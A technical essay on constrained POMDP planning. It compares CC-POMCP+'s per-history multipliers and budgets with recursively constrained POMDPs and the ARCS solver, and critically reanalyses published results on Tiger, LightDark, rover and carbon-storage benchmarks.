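The rule for passing budgets down can give a history a negative budget. In Constrained LightDark, a first step of +10 has an expected cost of about 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. If the planner assigns that cost to the step itself, the histories after it receive a budget of (0.1 − 0.5)/0.95, or about −0.42. Costs are never negative, so no policy can meet this budget. Every visit adds at least 0.42α to λ(h), and if the step sizes sum to infinity, λ(h) grows without limit.

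CC-POMCP caps its multiplier, but the printed listing of CC-POMCP+ only keeps λ(h) from falling below zero. Copying CC-POMCP's cap wouldn't quite work, because Lee and colleagues derive it from the slack of a policy that stays under budget, and no such policy exists for a history whose budget is impossible to meet.

Some methods in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from experience, address a similar problem by setting a safety limit at every state and giving each state its own multiplier. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses these multipliers to detect states from which no policy can stay safe. A multiplier of zero means the limit isn't restricting the agent, a positive one means it is, and an infinite one means the limit can't be met. In practice, the method treats any multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*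 (2025), a method for planning the motion of self-driving cars, uses a threshold in the same way.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets a large upper bound λ_max to stop the multiplier from diverging. It also notes that at an infeasible state the reward drops out of the weighted objective, so the agent only tries to reduce danger. Similarly, it is reasonable for CC-POMCP+ to choose the lowest-cost continuation when the agent has already incurred more cost than it should have.

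A very large λ(h) can still harm the search, because the exploration bonus becomes too small to matter. The search then settles on whichever action happened to have a low early cost estimate and rarely tries the others. If another action has a lower true cost, the cost estimates for the history and its parent stay too high.

Noise can also make a budget look impossible to meet. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1, and the first simulation incurs the cost. The average immediate cost is then 1, so the next history gets a budget of about −0.95, although the correct value is about 0.08. If no further costs occur, the budget stays negative until the search has tried the action ten times. Meanwhile, the next history's multiplier rises even if nothing after that history incurs a cost. A high multiplier in the tree is therefore a less reliable warning than one in a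 fully trained policy. It may also just be a value copied from the parent.

### Fitting many multipliers instead of one

Stocco and colleagues don't prove that CC-POMCP+ converges, and the convergence argument for a single multiplier doesn't apply to it. That argument requires the measured cost to come from a policy that maximises reward minus the same λ times cost. In the cave, with λ = 3.9 everywhere, such a policy would enter and drive through, since that scores 10 − 7.8 = 2.2. Its cost of 2 would raise λ. In CC-POMCP+ the rover turns back under its inside multiplier, so the measured cost is 1 and the root's multiplier doesn't change. The update at the root is therefore not a step down the dual function of the original problem.

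Lee and colleagues' convergence theorem also assumes that the planner resets the tree after each update of λ. In CC-POMCP+ the tree stores the multipliers, so resetting it would delete them unless the planner saved them elsewhere.

If the tree is finite, it might be possible to prove convergence by working upward from the bottom. An action's average immediate cost depends on the states possible at h, not on any multiplier, so the remaining budgets settle as visits accumulate. The deepest multipliers would then have fixed budgets and could settle first, followed by those one level up. But the search would have to keep visiting every history and gradually give old averages less weight. Convergence would also be slow, because each level can settle only after the one below it.

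Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that their method may take longer to converge, depending on the starting values, because each multiplier "converges independently". The multipliers are not fully independent, though, because a parent's cost estimate depends on what its children's multipliers make the search do. The researchers add that the change mainly benefits problems where the search has to adapt its caution along the way, so users should weigh this benefit against the extra time.

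The number of histories makes the delay worse. With three actions and two observations, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 histories of four steps. If 10,000 simulations spread evenly over them, each history gets fewer than eight visits. A global multiplier would get 10,000 updates from the same search.

With so few visits, λ(h) stays close to the value copied from its parent. Suppose a history starts with a copied multiplier of 15 and a remaining budget of 1, and its best action earns 5 at a cost of 0.5. The search should take this action, but it favors doing nothing until λ(h) falls below 10. Doing nothing leaves the whole budget unused, so with step sizes of 1/n the multiplier falls by 1/n at the n-th update and takes 83 updates to drop below 10. If the remaining budget were 0.1 and the action earned 0.5 at a cost of 0.05, each step would be a tenth as large, and no realistic search would be long enough.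 Larger step sizes would help, but they would also make λ(h) more sensitive to noise.

Copying the parent's multiplier works better when the child's situation resembles the parent's. A history the search adds late also starts from a parent multiplier that has had time to adjust. The inside of the cave is a hard case because the right multiplier there is so different from the one at the mouth.

Memory is a smaller concern. With three actions and one cost, a node already stores 13 numbers: its own visit count and, for each action, the visit count, average reward, average cost and average immediate cost. Storing λ(h) adds a fourteenth. The planner doesn't need to store the remaining budget, because it passes the budget down during each simulation.

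This problem is harder in reinforcement learning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a safety limit at every point of a continuous state space would in theory require infinitely many multipliers. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* avoids this by learning a function that gives a multiplier for any state. A learned function can generalize from one state to similar ones. CC-POMCP+ stores a multiplier for each history, so it has to fit them separately even when two histories lead to almost the same belief.

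CC-POMCP+ also has two shortcomings that Stocco and colleagues attribute to the planners it builds on. Its costs and returns have high variance, and it lacks an anytime safety guarantee, which would let the agent stop the search at any moment and still get a safe action. The remaining budgets don't provide this guarantee because they only affect λ(h). If the search stops before λ(h) has risen far enough, the planner can still choose an action that exceeds the budget.

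### CPOMCPOW+ for continuous problems

Stocco and colleagues make the same change to CPOMCPOW, the planner for continuous actions and observations, and call the result CPOMCPOW+. They describe the extension as trivial and don't give a separate listing. Each history in the tree gets its own multiplier, each simulation carries a remaining budget down the tree, and the update on the way back up is the same.

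Progressive widening is essential here because without it, the search would almost never visit a history twice, so λ(h) would stay at its copied value.

Local multipliers can also limit the harm when the first few actions sampled by action widening are all over budget. With a global multiplier, a bad first sample at the root can raise λ for the whole tree. In CPOMCPOW+, a lack of good actions at a history further down directly raises the multiplier there and any multipliers that later histories copy from it, and it can still affect the histories above through their cost estimates.

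Even with widening, visits drop quickly with depth. Suppose a history with 10,000 visits has seven actions, as in Constrained LightDark, and each action can have up to 4·N^0.25 observation branches after N tries. If the search divides its visits evenly, each action gets about 1,430 tries and 25 branches, so each history one step down gets about 58 visits. One step further down, the average is about 1.2 visits, and most multipliers have had no update. A real search concentrates on the actions that look best, so multipliers along those paths get many more updates. Elsewhere in the tree, λ(h) is nearly a copy of a multiplier from higher up.

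## Whether local budgets solve the same problem

CC-POMCP+ gives every history its own remaining budget, while a CPOMDP has a single limit on expected cost from the start. A policy can be optimal under the single limit and still exceed the remaining budget at some of the histories it reaches. A planner that enforces local budgets may therefore be solving a stricter problem than the one its designer specified.

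### A rover that drives into the rocks

Ho and colleagues show this with a simplified version of their rover example, which has a cost budget of 5 and no discounting. The rover can bypass the tunnels, which earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 5. It can instead drive up to tunnel A at no cost and get a sensor reading, which is equally likely to be bad (rocks) or good (no rocks). Going through tunnel A then earns 12, with an expected cost of 8 after a bad reading and 2 after a good one. After either reading, the rover can instead take a fallback route that earns less.

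Going through tunnel A after either reading has an expected cost of ½·8 + ½·2 = 5, which meets the budget. It earns 2 points more than the bypass for the same expected cost. Any policy that sometimes uses the fallback or the bypass earns less than 12, so always entering tunnel A is the optimal CPOMDP policy.

The policy looks wrong after a bad reading, because the rover enters the tunnel at an expected cost of 8 even though it has incurred no cost yet and the fallback would keep its expected cost within 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction", and it happens in half of all runs. The policy is deterministic, so banning randomised policies wouldn't prevent it. It happens because the constraint lets the low cost after a good reading offset the high cost after a bad one.

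### Why replanning reverses the choice

An online planner searches again after the reading. If it still has a budget of 5, tunnel A exceeds that budget after a bad reading, so the new plan takes the fallback. The rover earns 12 after a good reading and much less after a bad one. Ho and colleagues point out that the average of the two is below 10, so the rover would have done better to take the bypass at the start.

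The reversal depends on the budget that the planner carries forward. If that budget were 8 after a bad reading and 2 after a good one, the original plan would still be optimal after either reading, and replanning would change nothing. Lee and colleagues give two ways to revise CC-POMCP's budget. The one that depends on the observation would give 8 and 2, while the one in their pseudocode gives 5 in both cases.

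### Haviv's example and the residual constraint

Haviv described a similar conflict in 1996 for an agent that sees the state, in an example that Chong and colleagues reproduce. The process starts at x and moves with equal probability to chain 1, which is a closed set of states, or to state y. In chain 1 the agent earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. At y it chooses between action a, which leads to a chain where it earns $10 per step, and action b, which leads to a chain where it earns $20 per step but spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

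Choosing b gives a combined share of ½·(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, which is over the limit, so the agent must choose a. But an agent that started at y could choose b, since 0.1 is within the limit, and would earn twice as much. The optimal policy from x is therefore not optimal for the same problem started at y. Haviv took this as a violation of Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.

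Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. If the agent reaches y with probability p, the limit there is whatever the other branches leave over, divided by p:

(0.125 − ½·0.2) / ½ = 0.05

Under a limit of 0.05, only action a is allowed at y. Chong and colleagues call the change in the limit, here 0.075, the "residual slackness". The same arithmetic for the rover gives (5 − ½·2)/½ = 8 after a bad reading, which equals the cost of tunnel A. Haviv's agent must be more careful at y than an agent that starts there, while the rover may be less careful.

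The reply holds because a policy that is optimal from x leaves no other continuation from y that earns more within the residual limit. If there were one, the agent could switch to it and improve the whole policy without breaking the original limit.

Chong and colleagues derive the result from a theorem whose conditions Haviv's example doesn't meet. The theorem assumes that one average value satisfies Bellman's equation on every path. In chain 1, where the reward is zero and the agent is over the limit, that value can't be positive, but after action a it must be at least 10. The figure of 0.05 is still correct, because the switching argument doesn't need the theorem.

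### Whether the changing limit is a defect

The case against the CPOMDP is that the agent's decisions depend on events that can no longer happen. At y, the agent knows that it will never enter chain 1, yet chain 1 is the only reason it can't choose b. Chong and colleagues call this a legitimate concern and give an example that makes it worse. A person has a small chance ε of winning a lottery, and the expected share of time spent broke must not exceed 0.3. Someone who loses and saves carefully is broke 20% of the time, so the losing branch leaves some of the limit unused. All of that goes to the winner, whose limit becomes

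0.3 + 0.1·(1/ε − 1)

With a 1% chance of winning, this limit is 10.2. A share of time can't exceed 1, so the limit doesn't restrict the winner, and the optimal policy is to squander everything.

The case in favour is that the agent is doing what the designer asked. If a fleet of 1,000 rovers goes through tunnel A, about 500 get bad readings and 500 get good ones, so the total expected damage is 500·8 + 500·2 = 5,000 and the reward is 12,000. If they all take the bypass, the damage is also 5,000 but the reward is only 10,000. An operator who pays for all repairs out of one account has no reason to prefer the bypass. The argument is weaker for a single rover, because if it gets a bad reading, the lower damage it would have had after a good one doesn't offset the damage to its wheels.

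Ho and colleagues object on more practical grounds that nobody can compute the residual limit without first solving the rest of the problem. The planner can't determine that a cost of 8 is acceptable after a bad reading until it has determined that the rover will go through tunnel A, at a cost of 2, after a good one. Ordinary dynamic programming doesn't work here because it solves each later decision separately, and these two decisions depend on each other.

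Haviv's own remedy was to require every path to meet the limit, which stops the lottery winner from squandering. In his original example, however, no policy satisfies this requirement, because half of all paths enter chain 1 and spend 20% of their time in bad states. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect. The limit would then apply to the two chains that follow y but not to chain 1, and b would be optimal from both x and y.

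*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) also resolves Haviv's example, by constraining a measure of risk that stays consistent from one step to the next. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) points out that whether a policy is consistent depends on which later problems one compares it with. The rover's policy is consistent if the later budgets are 8 and 2, but inconsistent if they are both 5.

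### The recursively constrained POMDP

Ho and colleagues choose the second set of budgets and make them part of the problem. Their recursively constrained POMDP, or RC-POMDP, has the same states, rewards and costs as a CPOMDP, but its policy must satisfy

V_C(b) ≤ d(h)

at every history h that it can reach, where b is the belief at h. The bound d starts at the full budget, d(h₀) = ĉ. After action a, each next history h′ gets

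d(h′) = ( d(h) − C(b, a) ) / γ

Ho and colleagues call a policy that meets all of these bounds admissible.

The bound doesn't depend on the observation, so in the rover example it is 5 after either reading. Tunnel A is inadmissible after a bad reading, and the best admissible policy is the bypass. Every admissible policy also meets the original limit, which is the bound at h₀, so the best reward in an RC-POMDP is never higher than in the corresponding CPOMDP, and in this example it is 2 points lower.

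An RC-POMDP rules out plans that the agent already expects to be too costly, but it doesn't guarantee that every run stays within budget. C(b, a) is the expected cost under the agent's belief, so a rover that goes through tunnel A after a good reading uses 2 units of its bound, even though it hits rocks in a fifth of those cases and incurs a cost of 10.

An RC-POMDP can have no admissible policy even when the CPOMDP has a solution, and this happens whenever chance can take the agent somewhere it can't meet its bound. In Kurečka and colleagues' example, the agent can meet the overall limit of 0.5, but half the time it reaches a state with an unavoidable cost of 1, where the bound is also 0.5. If the agent has no other first action, the RC-POMDP has no solution. Designers can relax the requirement by applying it only to the first k steps. With k = 1, only the original limit remains. Ho and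 colleagues concentrate on the case where the requirement applies at every step.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) also limits the future cost after every reachable history, in a model where the agent can see the state. The limit depends only on the current state and ignores past cost. Suppose the limit is 5 everywhere, there is no discounting, and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. An RC-POMDP allows 1 more unit of expected cost, while Gan and Mandal's model still allows 5, provided the plan also met the limit when it started. With discounting, their model can be stricter. At γ = 0.95, if the agent incurs no cost for ten steps, an RC-POMDP bound of 5 grows to about 8.4, while theirs stays at 5.

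The agent may still need to remember its history. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, two starting states with cost limits of 0 and 1 both lead to a state where a reward of 1 comes with a cost of 1. An agent that acts on the current state alone can never take the reward, because it might have come from the first starting state. An agent that remembers where it started can take it half the time. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, but they can compute nearly optimal policies with memory in polynomial time if they allow small violations of the limits.

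### Why no coin toss is necessary

Ho and colleagues prove that if an RC-POMDP has an admissible policy, it has an optimal policy that is deterministic. The proof starts from an optimal policy that randomises between two actions at some history. Each action leads to its own later histories, and the policy must meet the bound at all of them, so a low cost after one action can't offset a high cost after the other, as it can in a CPOMDP.

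The remaining case is an action that exceeds the bound at the history h where the agent takes it. If the agent meets the bound at every history that follows the action, its expected future cost from those histories is at most (d(h) − C(b, a))/γ. Discounting this by γ and adding the immediate cost C(b, a) gives at most d(h). So an action that exceeds the bound at h must also lead to a later history where the bound fails, and the randomised policy would not have been admissible.

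Both actions are therefore admissible on their own, and the agent can take the one with the higher reward. Repeating this at every history removes all the randomness. In the two-plan example with a budget of 1, the risky plan leaves a bound of 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent can't give it any positive probability in a mixture.

Bellman's principle holds again if the planner treats the belief and the bound together as the state, (b, d), because the next pair depends only on the current pair, the action and the observation. To decide what the rover should do after a bad reading, the planner needs to know the belief and that d = 5, but not what the rover would have done after a good reading. At each pair, it takes the action with the highest reward among those that let it stay within the bound. As it repeats this calculation, its reward values converge to the optimal ones.

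The convergence result assumes that the planner knows from the start which pairs have an admissible policy, but finding that out is a substantial part of the problem. A pair may look safe for twenty steps and run out of budget on the twenty-first, and with an infinite horizon there is no last step at which the planner could confirm that the pair is safe.

### How ARCS finds an admissible policy

Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS (Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search), handles this with a fallback policy. Before the main search, it computes a policy that minimizes expected cost, ignoring reward. It then builds a tree in which each node stores a belief, its bound d, and upper and lower limits on the reward and cost that the agent can achieve from there. The agent follows the fallback policy wherever the tree ends.

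ARCS repeats three operations:

1. It extends the tree along a path from the root. Half the time it picks actions and observations at random. The rest of the time it uses the heuristics of SARSOP, a solver for ordinary POMDPs, which favour promising actions and the observations that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty.
2. It updates each node on the path from the nodes below, choosing the action with the highest guaranteed reward among those whose cost is certain to be within d. If there is none, it chooses the lowest-cost action and marks the node as inadmissible for now.
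3. It removes nodes where even the lowest possible cost exceeds d, and any action that could lead to such a node. It also removes actions that can't match the guaranteed reward of an admissible alternative.

Each node also has an admissible horizon, the number of steps for which ARCS can guarantee that the policy meets its bounds. At the edge of the tree, ARCS computes this horizon from C_max, the largest cost that the low-cost policy can incur in one step. Suppose d = 1 and γ = 0.95. If C_max is 0.05, the total discounted cost can't exceed 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, so the guarantee holds indefinitely. If C_max is 0.1, the guarantee covers only 13 steps, and ARCS has to search further or find a better estimate.

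ARCS stops when the root has an unlimited horizon and its upper and lower bounds on reward are within a chosen distance of each other. Ho and colleagues prove that any policy it then returns is admissible and nearly optimal. But on some problems ARCS won't stop, because its estimates are conservative and an admissible policy may be infinitely deep in the tree.

### The benchmarks

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with several offline CPOMDP solvers. The most useful comparisons are with CGCP, Walraven and Spaan's column generation method, and with a version of CGCP that replans after every step using the belief and the bound d(h). ARCS and CGCP had 300 seconds to plan, and the replanning version had 300 seconds for each action. The results are averages over 1,000 simulated runs, or 100 for the replanning version.

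The percentages in the table are the share of runs in which d(h) became negative. Ho and colleagues call this the violation rate, but it differs from the share of runs whose actual cost exceeds the budget. A rover that enters tunnel A after a good reading and hits rocks doesn't count as a violation, while one that enters after a bad reading does, even if it finds no rocks.

| Problem and budget | CGCP: reward, cost, share | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
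|---|---|---|---|
| Rover example, 5 | 12.00, 5.19, 51% | 6.12, 3.25, 0% | 10.00, 5.00, 0% |
| Constrained Tiger, 3 | −1.69, 3.00, 75% | −2.98, 2.93, 14% | −5.75, 2.98, 0% |
| Rocksample, 4 × 4 grid with 4 rocks, 1 | 10.43, 0.51, 51% | 1.68, 0.72, 78% | 6.52, 0.52, 0% |
| Rocksample, 5 × 5 grid with 7 rocks, 1 | 11.98, 1.00, 41% | 9.64, 0.99, 18% | 11.77, 0.95, 0% |
| Rocksample, 7 × 7 grid with 8 rocks, 1 | 10.78, 0.95, 36% | 11.17, 0.93, 20% | 6.61, 0.96, 0% |
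| Tunnels, 1 | 1.61, 1.01, 50% | 1.22, 0.68, 31% | 1.03, 0.44, 0% |

The rover example came out as the theory predicts. CGCP earned 12 and broke the recursive bound in about half its runs, ARCS took the bypass, and replanning was worse than either. A reward of 6.12 is about what the rover would get from earning 12 after a good reading and nothing after a bad one. (The sensor in this test was 85% accurate, so the expected costs of tunnel A were 8.5 and 1.5, which still average 5.)

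ARCS scored 0% on every problem because it was built to meet that requirement. CGCP's average costs were close to or below the budget on all six problems, so it was solving the CPOMDP it was given. Its percentages show how often an optimal or nearly optimal CPOMDP policy relies on low costs in some histories to offset high costs in others. Ho and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is intrinsic to the formulation rather than a rare exception. The six problems give reasonable support for that, although some were chosen to show the behaviour.

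In the Tunnels problem, the rover chooses among three tunnels with rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, which contain rocks with probability 0.8, 0.4 and 0. CGCP went into the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even when it had observed rocks there. ARCS never did, and chose between the other two according to what it observed. Its average cost was 0.44, so on average it left more than half of the budget unused. Under a recursive bound, the agent can't transfer that unused budget to the runs where it would earn the most reward.

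Replanning reduced the share of runs over the bound on most problems but did not eliminate it. Each new plan also solves a CPOMDP, so low costs after good observations can still offset high costs after bad ones. On the smallest Rocksample problem, the share rose to 78%. A run counts only if its expected cost exceeds 1, so the average cost should be at least 0.78, but it was 0.72. With 100 runs, sampling error could explain the difference.

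ARCS earned almost as much reward as CGCP on the second Rocksample problem but 39% less on the third. Part of this loss comes from the search itself. Ho and colleagues also ran the problems with a budget of 1,000, which makes every policy admissible, so the stricter constraints had no effect. In these runs, ARCS could guarantee a reward of only 15.3 on the second Rocksample problem after 1,000 seconds, while SARSOP and CGCP reached 24.0. On Constrained Tiger, it reached −1.4 after 300 seconds, compared with 1.93 for SARSOP. The gaps in the table therefore overstate how much the recursive constraints reduce reward on the larger problems.

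ARCS also does not scale to the problems that tree search can handle. On Rocksample with about 248,000 states, ARCS and CGCP both sent the rover straight to the exit without checking any rocks. Ho and colleagues left CC-POMCP out of the comparison because it lacks an anytime safety guarantee, and they mention online tree search as future work.

### What CC-POMCP+ has in common with an RC-POMDP

Stocco and colleagues present their method as a planner for ordinary CPOMDPs and test it on those. They say only that it "could also be used" to plan online in RC-POMDPs. The comparison below is an inference from the two sets of update rules, and neither paper makes it.

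The remaining budget that CC-POMCP+ passes down the tree is the RC-POMDP bound with the average of the sampled costs, c̄(h, a), in place of the expected cost C(b, a). CC-POMCP has no budgets below the root during its search. It compares only the total expected cost with ĉ, so one branch can use what another leaves unspent. In the rover example, the rules give these budgets:

| Rule | After a bad reading | After a good reading |
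|---|---|---|
| Expected cost under the optimal CPOMDP policy | 8 | 2 |
| RC-POMDP bound | 5 | 5 |
| CC-POMCP+, during the search | 5 | 5 |
| CC-POMCP, during the search | none | none |
| CC-POMCP, after a real step without randomising | 5 | 5 |

The last two rows show an inconsistency in CC-POMCP. During the first search, always entering tunnel A has an expected cost of 5, which meets the budget, so a low λ is enough and the rover drives up to the tunnel. If it then gets a bad reading, the planner starts a new search with a budget of 5, λ rises, and the rover gives up on the tunnel. Because the limit it acts under differs from the one it planned under, the rover can earn less than the 10 points available from the bypass.

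With local multipliers, the first search already accounts for the later limit. After a bad reading, the expected cost of 8 exceeds the remaining budget of 5, so λ(h) rises until the search selects the fallback. After a good reading, λ(h) falls and the search keeps tunnel A. The estimated reward for driving up to the tunnel then drops below 10, and the planner chooses the bypass, which is the optimal RC-POMDP policy. Local multipliers therefore lead the search toward solving the stricter problem, and the resulting policy earns 2 points less than the optimal CPOMDP policy. But if the planner will replan with a budget of 5 anyway, the bypass is also the better choice in practice.

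Even with perfect cost estimates, CC-POMCP+ doesn't solve exactly the same problem as an RC-POMDP. Its multipliers penalize cost but don't forbid it, and it keeps CC-POMCP's routine for mixing near-tied actions. If the safe and risky plans from the two-plan example are single actions at a history with a remaining budget of 1, CC-POMCP+ can take each half the time. An RC-POMDP doesn't allow this, because the risky action leaves a bound of −1. CC-POMCP+ also passes −1 to the next history, but by then the agent has incurred the cost, and a high multiplier can't undo it.

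CC-POMCP+ can also choose actions that lead to rare histories that can't meet their budgets. Suppose an action has no immediate cost and is harmless 99% of the time, but 1% of the time it leads to a history where every continuation costs 10. With a budget of 1, the action is inadmissible in an RC-POMDP, and ARCS would remove it from the tree. In CC-POMCP+, the multiplier at the bad history grows but doesn't affect which action is chosen there, since every option costs the same. The parent history's estimated cost is only 0.1, which is below its budget, so its multiplier falls to zero and the search takes the action.

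Local budgets can be looser than the original limit. In Kurečka and colleagues' example, CC-POMCP+ gives both states a remaining budget of 0.5 during the search. The agent can therefore incur a cost of 0.5 in the state where it could avoid all cost, which is the same overrun that CC-POMCP's budget revision causes between real steps. The multipliers at the root rise, but they no longer control the agent's choices in that state. A search with one global multiplier would keep raising λ until the agent stopped incurring cost there, which is the correct plan for the CPOMDP. Local budgets guarantee the original limit only if the agent meets its remaining budget at every history it might reach.

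## What the experiments show about safety and return

A search that solves a stricter problem should incur less cost but may also earn less reward. Stocco and colleagues compared global and local multipliers on three problems, and the results on two of them fit this pattern. The figures after ± are standard errors, and the last column is the violation rate.

| Problem | Budget | Runs | Multiplier | Reward | Cost | Runs over budget |
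|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Tiger | 0.9 | 100 | Global | −4.83 ± 0.82 | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 59% |
| Constrained Tiger | 0.9 | 100 | Local | −16.17 ± 0.79 | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 27% |
| Constrained LightDark | 0.1 | 100 | Global | 30.31 ± 7.56 | 0.092 ± 0.027 | 10% |
| Constrained LightDark | 0.1 | 100 | Local | 28.00 ± 7.47 | 0.017 ± 0.012 | 2% |
| Constrained Spillpoint | 0 | 10 | Global | 3.90 ± 0.55 | 0.001 ± 0.000 | 80% |
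| Constrained Spillpoint | 0 | 10 | Local | 3.93 ± 0.55 | 0.001 ± 0.000 | 90% |

In Tiger and LightDark, the planner with a global multiplier already had an average cost below the budget. The objective in a CPOMDP is to maximise reward subject to that condition, so by this measure the global planner was at least as good as the planner with local multipliers on both problems, and much better in Tiger. Local multipliers improved the violation rate, which neither planner optimises.

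Stocco and colleagues judge the results by a different standard. They count violations of the cost constraint run by run, and they prefer a lower reward to a violation. A designer who cares about individual runs may well agree, but the CPOMDP doesn't include that preference.

### Constrained Tiger

Tiger is an old test problem for planning under uncertainty, with only two states, three actions and two observations. An agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either one, and treasure is behind the other. The agent can open either door or listen for the tiger. Listening isn't free, and what the agent hears can be wrong, according to the introduction to the software package *pomdp*. In the constrained version, high reward comes with high cost.

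Listening is valuable because it lowers the agent's chance of opening the tiger's door. If the agent hears correctly 85% of the time, listening once lowers that chance from 50% to 15%, and two reports that agree lower it to about 3%.

With a global multiplier, λ settled at a low value, the search concentrated on actions with high reward and high cost, and the agent opened a door at once. With local multipliers, λ settled at a higher value at the root than deeper in the search tree. The search then used more of its simulations on listening, and the agent listened before opening a door.

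A low λ is the correct response to a budget that doesn't bind, and the budget here probably doesn't, so the first tree may not be the failure of exploration that Stocco and colleagues present it as. The 59% of runs that went over budget had an average cost of at most 0.66/0.59, or about 1.1. Each had a cost above 0.9, so the figures fit one accident per run with a cost of about 1. Opening a door blindly would then have an expected cost of about 0.5, well within the budget of 0.9, and the planner should have done it if it earned the most reward.

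A budget of 0.9 also makes the violation rate depend on when accidents happen. If an accident has a cost of 1 and γ is 0.95, its discounted cost is 0.9025 at the third step, which exceeds the budget, but 0.857 at the fourth, which doesn't. A run in which the agent listens three times and then opens the wrong door therefore doesn't count as a violation. This timing effect can't be the main reason for the improvement, because average cost also fell by more than half, and delaying accidents by a few steps would lower it only slightly.

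In Tiger, local multipliers made the agent safer but also made it earn much less reward. The violation rate fell by 32 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, and the reward fell by 11 points, ten times the standard error of that difference. Sampling error can't explain either change.

The value of that trade depends on the designer's alternatives. A crude one is to choose at random before each run, letting CC-POMCP act with a probability of 45% and otherwise listening forever. If listening carries no safety cost, this has an average cost of 0.45 · 0.66 = 0.30 and a violation rate of 0.45 · 59% = 27%, the same as CC-POMCP+.

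The mixture's reward depends on the penalty for listening. If the agent loses one point each time, listening forever scores −20 at γ = 0.95 and the mixture scores about −13, three points better than CC-POMCP+. The mixture stays ahead as long as listening forever scores above −25. These payoffs are assumptions, and nobody would deploy an agent that never opens a door in most of its runs. But if the payoffs are roughly right, a designer could match the safety figures of CC-POMCP+ with a higher return by making the original planner inactive half the time.

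The violation rate of 27% also looks high for an agent that listens first. If listening is 85% accurate, an agent that listens once and opens the door that seems safer would have an accident in 15% of runs. CC-POMCP+ may have listened too little in some runs, or the constrained version may use a less accurate signal. In either case, CC-POMCP+ earned a low reward without getting all the safety that listening can usually provide.

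### Constrained LightDark

The LightDark results are more favourable to local multipliers. Average cost fell from 0.092 to 0.017 and the violation rate fell from 10% to 2%, while average reward hardly changed. LightDark also tests the argument for local multipliers more directly, because the agent should take a fairly large step toward the light and then become more careful near the cliff.

Stocco and colleagues recorded which first moves the search tried and which the agent chose. The figures for the four remaining moves (0, −1, −5 and −10) come from subtracting the reported shares from 100%.

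| First move | Share of search, global | Share of search, local | Chosen, global | Chosen, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 8% | 34% | 5% | 0% |
| +5 | 49% | 63% | 65% | 82% |
| +10 | 9% | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| Other four | 34% | 1% | 21% | 18% |

The search with local multipliers devoted more of its simulations to +5, the largest safe step toward the light, and the agent chose that step more often (82% versus 65%). If these shares come from 100 runs per planner, the difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real.

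However, the global search spent about half its simulations on +5, far more than on any other move, and the agent chose +5 in about two thirds of runs. These results don't fit the strong claim that a global multiplier always leads the search to a cautious or dangerous outcome and never to the best plan. They fit the weaker claim that local multipliers help a search of limited length concentrate on a good plan.

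Part of the safety gain comes from avoiding a first step of +10, which puts the agent beyond the edge about half the time. The global planner chose that step in 9% of runs, which accounts for violations in about 4.5% of runs, a little under half of the 10% that Stocco and colleagues observed. The other violations must come from later decisions, where more careful behaviour near the cliff could matter, but the published figures don't break down what happened after the first move.

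Stocco and colleagues conclude that their method reduces the simulations spent on unsafe or overly cautious actions. The share spent on +10 fell, but the share spent on +1, the most cautious step toward the light, rose from 8% to 34%. Most of the efficiency gain came from the other four moves, which received a third of the simulations with the global multiplier and almost none with local multipliers.

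Oddly, the agent with local multipliers still chose one of those four moves in 18% of runs, after giving them about 1% of its simulations. The rule for near-tied actions may be responsible. Its tolerance is wide for seldom-tried actions, so a poorly explored move can count as tied with the best one and then be picked at random. If so, a stricter rule for the final choice might improve the planner without changing its multipliers.

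The evidence that safety came at no loss of reward is weak. Rewards vary widely between runs because an agent gains 100 points if it stops at the goal and loses 100 if it stops elsewhere. The planners' average rewards differ by 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 10.6, so the true effect of local multipliers could be anything from a loss of about 23 points to a gain of about 19. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level would require around 3,500 runs of each planner.

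The evidence on safety is better but still modest. If both planners had the same true violation rate, a split at least as uneven as 10 violations to 2 would occur about 3% of the time. Their average costs differ by about 2.5 standard errors. It is also uncertain whether the global planner met the budget, since its true average cost could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.15.

This budget permits a violation rate of roughly 10%, because each run that went over budget incurred a cost of about 0.9, equivalent to one early step beyond the edge. A designer who wants a lower violation rate would need to set a lower budget.

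### Constrained Spillpoint

The third problem is a simplified model of underground carbon dioxide storage. Corso, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *A POMDP Model for Safe Geological Carbon Sequestration* (2022). An operator injects carbon dioxide into a reservoir whose shape is uncertain. The buoyant gas rises and collects in pockets under the reservoir's top surface. When a pocket is full, the gas spills into the next one. If the spill point connects to a fault, any gas that passes through counts as leaked.

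The two-dimensional model tracks only buoyancy, so it takes little compute to simulate. The original version rewards storage and penalises leaks. Stocco and colleagues followed Jamgochian and colleagues in replacing the penalty with a cost constraint. They set the budget at zero, so any leak counts as a violation.

The two planners performed almost identically. Eight of ten runs leaked with a global multiplier and nine of ten with local ones. Ten runs per planner are too few to detect anything but a very large effect, since a planner that leaks in eight of ten could easily have a true leak rate of 50% or 95%.

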